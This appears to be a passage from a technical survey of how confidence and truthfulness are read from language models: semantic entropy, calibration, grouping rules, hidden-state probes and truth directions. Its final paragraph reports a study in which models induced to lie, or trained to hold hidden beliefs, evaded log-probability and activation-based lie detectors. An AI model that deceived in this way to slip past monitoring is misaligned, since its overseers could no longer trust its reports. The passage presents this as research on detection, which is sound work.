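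The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher samples several answers to the same question, sorts them into groups with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have an entropy of zero, even if the model phrases them differently. If seven mean "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Rome", the entropy is 0.80. High entropy is a sign that the model may be making up its answer.

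In the original method, a classifier checks whether two answers imply each other, and those that do go into the same group. If the classifier failed to detect this for "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", it might split the group of seven into four and three. The entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.28 and the largest group's share would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, although the model had given the same ten answers.

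### When grouped answers are calibrated

Entropy measures how much the answers disagree, but it is not a probability of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the probability of the largest group as the model's confidence. If $B$ is the rule that assigns each answer $z$ to a group, the probability of group $k$ is

$$\pi(k \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z) = k} P(z \mid x)$$

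A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, its most probable group is right on 70% of the questions where that group has a probability of 0.70.

Models learn to predict text, and nothing in their training mentions groups of answers, so there is no obvious reason for this to happen. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct text. Suppose a model gives its top group 0.70 on a set of questions where that group is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

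$$-0.6 \log 0.7 - 0.4 \log 0.3 = 0.696$$

Lowering the probability of every answer in the top group until the group totals 0.60 would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment based only on the top group's probability would reduce the loss.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. Training should already have made any adjustment that is easy to learn, and this one should be easy if the model can predict, before writing a word, how its answers will be distributed over the groups. Three predictions follow. Models trained only to predict text should be calibrated when they answer directly. Further training that rewards preferred replies can break the calibration, because it no longer minimises the same loss. Reasoning before the answer can also break it, because the model can't yet predict where the reasoning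 will lead.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the models trained only on text were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, calibration suffered little from training on example replies but a lot from training on preferences between replies.

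When the text-only models reasoned first on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest majority of the samples, so its share was a poor estimate of the chance that it was right. For example, if the most common answer has 60% of the samples and is right every time, the confidence is 0.60 and the accuracy is 100%.

Results were similar for single words and full sentences, so calibration doesn't depend on a fixed set of labels. A question may still get a different probability in each format, since two sets of confidence scores can both be well calibrated and disagree about individual questions.

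### The rule that decides which answers mean the same

Calibration doesn't determine which grouping rule to use either. Nakkiran and colleagues' proof holds for any rule, even one that groups answers by their first letter. Suppose we ask a model where Marie Curie was born, and it answers "Warsaw" 50% of the time, "Kraków" 30% and "Paris" 20%. Its confidence is 0.50 if we group the answers by city and 0.80 if we group them by country. Both figures could come from perfectly calibrated scores, because they are the probabilities of different claims.

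Rules for grouping answers also differ in less obvious ways. The grouping prompt in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) counts "I'm pretty sure it's X" as the same answer as "X". This makes sense for identifying the answer but discards the doubt in the wording. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) rejects one criterion of equivalence as too strict and has a language model apply a broader one. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model that checked whether answers implied each other scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on measures of agreement with a person's grouping, where 1 is perfect.

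Judgments about pairs may not produce consistent groups. A judge might accept "about 1950" as equivalent to "1950 or 1951", and "1950 or 1951" as equivalent to "1951", but reject "about 1950" and "1951". *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) puts all linked answers into one group, so the groups never overlap, but a chain of near-synonyms can join answers that the judge considered different.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that these rules now limit the methods more than the formulas that turn groups into a score do. They tested common ways of comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer contradicted the other on the key fact. Classifiers that check implication made the opposite mistake,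 giving an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as a three-word reply and a full sentence that both name Paris.

Their replacement is an encoder that reads the question together with each answer. They trained it to place two correct answers to a question close together and an incorrect one further away, assuming that all correct answers mean the same thing. Adding it to existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. The encoder still depends on outside judgment, because another language model decided which training answers were correct.

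Even a good rule for grouping phrases gives only the probability that the model will express a certain meaning. In Dixon's medical example, the probabilities of the phrases that mean "urgent" add up to 0.60, but calibration against a reference might put the probability that the case is urgent at 0.51. Two defensible grouping rules can also give different totals from the same model output, so a researcher has to choose one before calibrating.

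In Dixon's experiments with two models, probabilities derived from phrases did better than the numerical confidence the same models printed. Smolin and Wilder got favourable results for stated probabilities, but they tested whether a stated number predicts the model's other responses. A number can do that well even when it is wrong about the world, so the two findings are compatible.

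## Reading a judgment from hidden states

Grouping answers by meaning still starts from what the model writes. Researchers can also bypass the written answer and score the hidden state directly. A linear readout, or probe, multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

A simple way to choose the weights $w$ is to collect hidden states for questions with known answers, then subtract the average state of the negative cases from that of the positive ones.

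No answer word appears in this formula, but the words can still influence the score. At the last layer, each logit is the dot product of the hidden state with a word's vector, so the log-odds of " Yes" over " No" are also a linear readout of that state. The state just before the answer therefore has to encode which word comes next. With an ordinary question, the model is about to write "Yes" whenever it judges an answer correct, and only then, so a readout fitted to such cases can pick up either the judgment or the next word.

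In a simplified example, a hidden state has only two entries. The judgment entry is 1 if the model judges a proposed answer correct and −1 if not. The word entry is 2 if the model is about to write "Yes" and −2 if it is about to write "No". When the prompt is "Is the answer correct?", the states are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the weights are (2, 4) and the scores are 10 and −10. When the prompt is "Is the answer incorrect?" and the model responds consistently, the states become (1, −2) and (−1, 2), with scores of −6 and 6. The readout now gives the higher score to the answer the model judges incorrect, although the judgment entry hasn't changed. Setting the weight of the word entry to zero would fix this, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which directions encode the word.

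### Searching for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to find a readout of truth without using any known answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they turn each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, to remove the difference between the two endings. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), chooses the probe that minimises the average of

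$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The right term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which is 0.85 for the first pair.

A probe that gets every answer backwards can also have a loss of zero, so Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for the better of the two orientations. On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models. The models' answer probabilities reached 67.2% after a correction that balanced the two labels, and a readout trained on known answers reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between prompts as that of the answer probabilities. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at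 the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

Subtracting the averages removes any effect of "Yes" and "No" that is the same for every question, but not effects that vary with the question. The offset corrections for log-odds have much the same limit.

A deeper objection is that the loss does not refer to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes/no property of the questions, a probe that tracks that property can have zero loss. For example, let $g(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. A probe with $p^+ = g(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - g(q)$ has zero loss because the two probabilities sum to one and the smaller is always zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express such a function or that training would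 find it.

Their experiments show that CCS probes can learn the wrong property. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated the two added words perfectly. In another test, a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review in each prompt, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

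Farquhar and colleagues also note that the Alice result could come entirely from the label words. Every text in a contrast pair ends with "positive" or "negative", so the probe may only detect whether this word matches the one attributed to Alice.

Readouts trained on known answers worked well in all these experiments, so the states still contained the right information, but the unsupervised methods found something more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the two texts but doesn't ensure that the next most prominent one reflects knowledge.

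### Comparing one input under different instructions

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, the study that tested verdicts with "No", "False" and "0" as labels for "correct", also looked for the judgment in the models' hidden states. Jang, Lee and colleagues gave each model a question, its own earlier answer, and an instruction such as "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." They read the final-layer state just before the verdict and fitted a readout to the benchmark's right answers, using the difference between average states.

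To find the directions that carry the instruction's effect, they kept the question and proposed answer $i$ fixed and compared the states under two instructions, $a$ and $b$:

$$d_i = h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}$$

They subtracted the average difference for each pair of instructions and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the remaining differences vary most. They kept only directions that two halves of the data agreed on, typically about eight out of several thousand dimensions. If $E$ is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the corrected weights are

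$$w_{\text{iso}} = (I - EE^\top)\, w$$

This removes the part of the readout that lies along those directions. In the two-entry example, the difference between the plain and negated questions is (0, 4) for answers judged correct and (0, −4) for the others. Both differences lie along the word entry, so the weights change from (2, 4) to (2, 0). The new weights give the right ranking for both questions.

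The differences came from five response formats (Yes/No, True/False, A for correct, B for correct, and a full sentence). Jang and colleagues added plain and negated versions of questions from two other tasks, which asked whether one sentence implies another and whether a reply is safe. None of these steps requires known answers. They held out the negated correctness question and the reversed labels for testing. The table gives the average AUROC over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

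| Test condition | Original readout | Corrected readout | Readout fitted to this condition | Verdict log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "0" for correct answers | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| "False" for correct answers | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "No" for correct answers | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |

Changing only the answer symbols had little effect on the original readout, which had an AUROC of 0.815 with both Yes/No and 1/0, and 0.798 with A/B. It failed mainly when the question was negative or a word had to mean its opposite. On the other two tasks, negation reduced the AUROC to about chance, and the correction raised it from 0.504 to 0.827 for implication and from 0.480 to 0.891 for safety.

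Individual models behave much like the two-entry example. Qwen 2.5 14B handled negation well on TriviaQA, where its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.855 with the plain question and 0.853 with the negated one. The AUROC of the original readout fell from 0.859 to 0.174, close to a complete reversal, because the model had changed its answer word as instructed. Qwen 2.5 7B often failed to change its answer word on MMLU, so the AUROC of its verdicts fell from 0.757 to 0.351, while that of the readout fell only from 0.779 to 0.733. The corrected readout scored 0.829 in the first case and 0.767 in the second.

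### Controls, and where the disruption begins

Paired differences could also include real changes of judgment, and the correction would then remove some of the judgment it is meant to recover. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs in which the model expressed the same judgment under both instructions. With this restriction, the median AUROC for the negated question was 0.784, compared with 0.805 for the full method and 0.694 without correction. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference, and removing the directions that best identify the instruction gave 0.695.

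The differences between response formats contributed much less to the correction than the negated questions from other tasks. On the negated correctness question, the corrected readout averaged 0.733 with the formats alone and 0.801 with the negated questions alone, which was almost the same as with both. Trying more pairs of answer words would therefore probably not have been enough to find the directions that made the readout worse.

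The disruption appears late in the network, as the next table shows. Each row uses a readout fitted at that depth.

| Depth | Original, Yes/No | Original, "No" means correct | Original, negated question | Corrected, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Three quarters | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| Nine tenths | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

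This fits the evidence from multiple-choice questions that models compute an answer before they select its label. It also suggests that reading an earlier layer is a simpler remedy. Halfway through the network, the uncorrected readout reaches 0.781 when "No" means correct, the same as the corrected readout at the final layer. The corrected readout at three quarters of the depth is about 0.03 higher, so the correction still helps somewhat, but most of the recovery is possible without it.

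Jang and colleagues also added the original readout's direction to the hidden state to test whether it influences the verdict. Adding one unit raised the log-odds of the label for "correct" by 1.30 when that label was A and by 0.46 when it was B. The averaging used for swapped letters gives an effect of 0.88 on the judgment and a push of 0.42 towards the letter A. So the direction influences the verdict, but its effect also depends on the labels. The researchers leave separate interventions on judgment and expression to later work.

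### What the recovered score measures

"Label-free" in the paper's title describes only how the researchers find the directions to remove. Fitting the readout still requires benchmark answers or the model's own verdicts. Anyone with benchmark answers can also fit one readout to states from both letter assignments, where A means correct in one and B means correct in the other. This did about as well as removing the directions, with an AUROC of 0.794 on the negated question and 0.789 when "No" meant correct. Removing the directions is most useful when labelled states are available in only one format.

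Jang and colleagues tested whether the model's own assessment stays the same when the instruction changes. They fitted the readout to the model's verdicts on the plain question, then applied it to states from the negated question. Its median AUROC for predicting the plain verdicts was 0.354 without correction and 0.925 with correction. On items where the two verdicts expressed opposite judgments, the corrected readout still predicted the plain verdict, with an AUROC of 0.953. They conclude that the instruction changes only how the model expresses its judgment.

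That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The readout was trained to predict answers to the plain question, so its success shows that the hidden state still contains information about how the model would have answered that question. It doesn't show that the plain answer was the model's real judgment and the negated answer a mistake in expressing it. A useful check would be to fit a readout to the negated answers and test it on the plain question.

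A readout fitted to benchmark answers may also track whether the model thinks an answer is correct instead of whether it is, since the two usually agree. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer mathematics and film questions and then judge their own answers. Lu compared wrong answers that a model confidently accepted with right answers that it confidently rejected. A readout of correctness should score the rejected right answers higher. But in all eight cases, readouts fitted to correctness on one subject and tested on the other tended to score the accepted wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874.

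Lu took the hidden states at the end of each answer, before the prompt asked the model for a "Yes" or "No" verdict. In further tests on multiple-choice questions, Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with X and Y, and tried both assignments of the letters. The direction associated with the model's own judgment still carried over better than the one associated with correctness in all 16 comparisons, and clearly better in 12. This makes a simple preference for "Yes" an unlikely explanation. The cases where judgment and correctness conflict are a selected set of confident errors, so they don't show how often ordinary readouts go wrong. But they suggest that "judgment" is a better name than "truth" for what Jang and colleagues recovered.

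The recovered score, like the score shared by several label pairs, gives a ranking and not a probability. The method subtracts the average difference between instructions before finding directions, so a constant offset can remain after the correction, and AUROC won't show it. The experiments cover only two-way judgments in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### Whether a truth direction carries over

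If models had one general direction for truth, researchers could fit a readout on easy statements and use it anywhere. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised method and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, the supervised classifier, trained on affirmative statements, failed on the same statements with "not" inserted.

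Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

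A readout fitted to affirmative statements by subtracting averages follows $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, truth lies along $t_G - t_P$, so the readout's response to it is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The readout ranks negated statements correctly if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction, does not separate them if the two are equally long, and ranks them backwards if the polarity direction is longer. The two-entry example illustrates this with lengths of 1 and 2.

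Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions together, using both kinds of statement. On topics missing from the training data, their classifier was 93.9% accurate on Llama 3 8B, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 84.8% for CCS. On 104 clear lies and truthful replies from role-playing scenarios, it was 93.8% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

However, the two-direction account depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used in Llama 3 8B, each explained about a third, and in later layers the general direction dominated. As the formula predicts, readouts fitted to affirmative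 statements in the early layers ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, while those fitted in the middle layers ranked them correctly.

Together with the results of Jang and colleagues, this is a reason to try the middle layers first. Truth can be confounded with the wording of the statement in early layers and with the wording of the reply in late layers. The best layer still varies by task, since truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts.

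Poulis and colleagues also found that asking for a judgment changes the readout's direction. For simple facts, readouts fitted to bare statements were almost at right angles to those fitted after the question "Is the following correct?" But readouts fitted after different questions were closely aligned, even though one question asked for TRUE or FALSE and another called for yes or no. So the direction seems to depend more on whether the prompt asks for a judgment than on which words the answer will use.

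Readouts transfer less well to harder tasks, even when the instruction stays the same. A readout trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A readout trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain the information, but in another form. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tentatively concludes that better models have more consistent directions, but it did not test models as advanced as GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues' readouts of log-odds likewise did worse on prompt wordings that were not in their training data.

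### A judge's Yes/No probability against its internal signals

Reading a judgment from hidden states is worthwhile only if it works better than using the probabilities of "YES" and "NO", which are much easier to obtain. Gulati and Wunder compared the two methods on the three models that checked their own mathematics solutions. Their probe is a small neural network that takes as input the outputs of 32 attention heads just before the verdict. They trained it on thousands of solutions marked right or wrong, whereas the renormalised probability of YES needs no training. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating right from wrong solutions on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

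| Model | Test set | Probability of YES | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe did better than the probability of YES in five of the six cases, and the difference in the sixth was not significant. Its advantage was larger for choosing a few solutions to review. On GSM8K, Gemma got about 80 of 1,319 problems wrong. A person who reviewed the 5% of solutions with the lowest probe scores would find about 39 of these errors, compared with about 21 using the probability of YES.

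AUROC can hide this advantage because it reflects every possible amount of review. Gulati and Wunder prove that if a share $\pi_0$ of the solutions is wrong, the proportion of errors caught, averaged over all review budgets from 0% to 100%, is

$$\frac{\pi_0}{2} + (1 - \pi_0)\,\text{AUROC}$$

For Qwen on GSM8K, this average is 0.83 for the probe and 0.84 for the probability of YES. But with a 5% budget, the probe caught 40.2% of the errors, compared with 30.8% for the probability of YES.

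The probe did worse in all six cases when it was trained on the other dataset, and the probability of YES then beat it in five of them. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the models and the maximum length of their solutions, so the drop can't be attributed to the problems alone. A detector that used only seven surface features, such as the solution's length and number of digits, sometimes transferred better. For Llama on MATH, its AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.595 for the transferred probe.

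The comparison on the same dataset is also biased towards the probe, because only the probe was trained on marked solutions. Gulati and Wunder acknowledge that a fairer test would train a classifier on the probability of YES together with surface features and other outputs. Until someone runs that test, it is unclear how much of the probe's advantage comes from the hidden states and how much from the training.

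Both kinds of signal can fail when a model has learned to say what it doesn't believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors based on log-probabilities and on hidden activations in 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. All of them did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that they confirmed from that reasoning.
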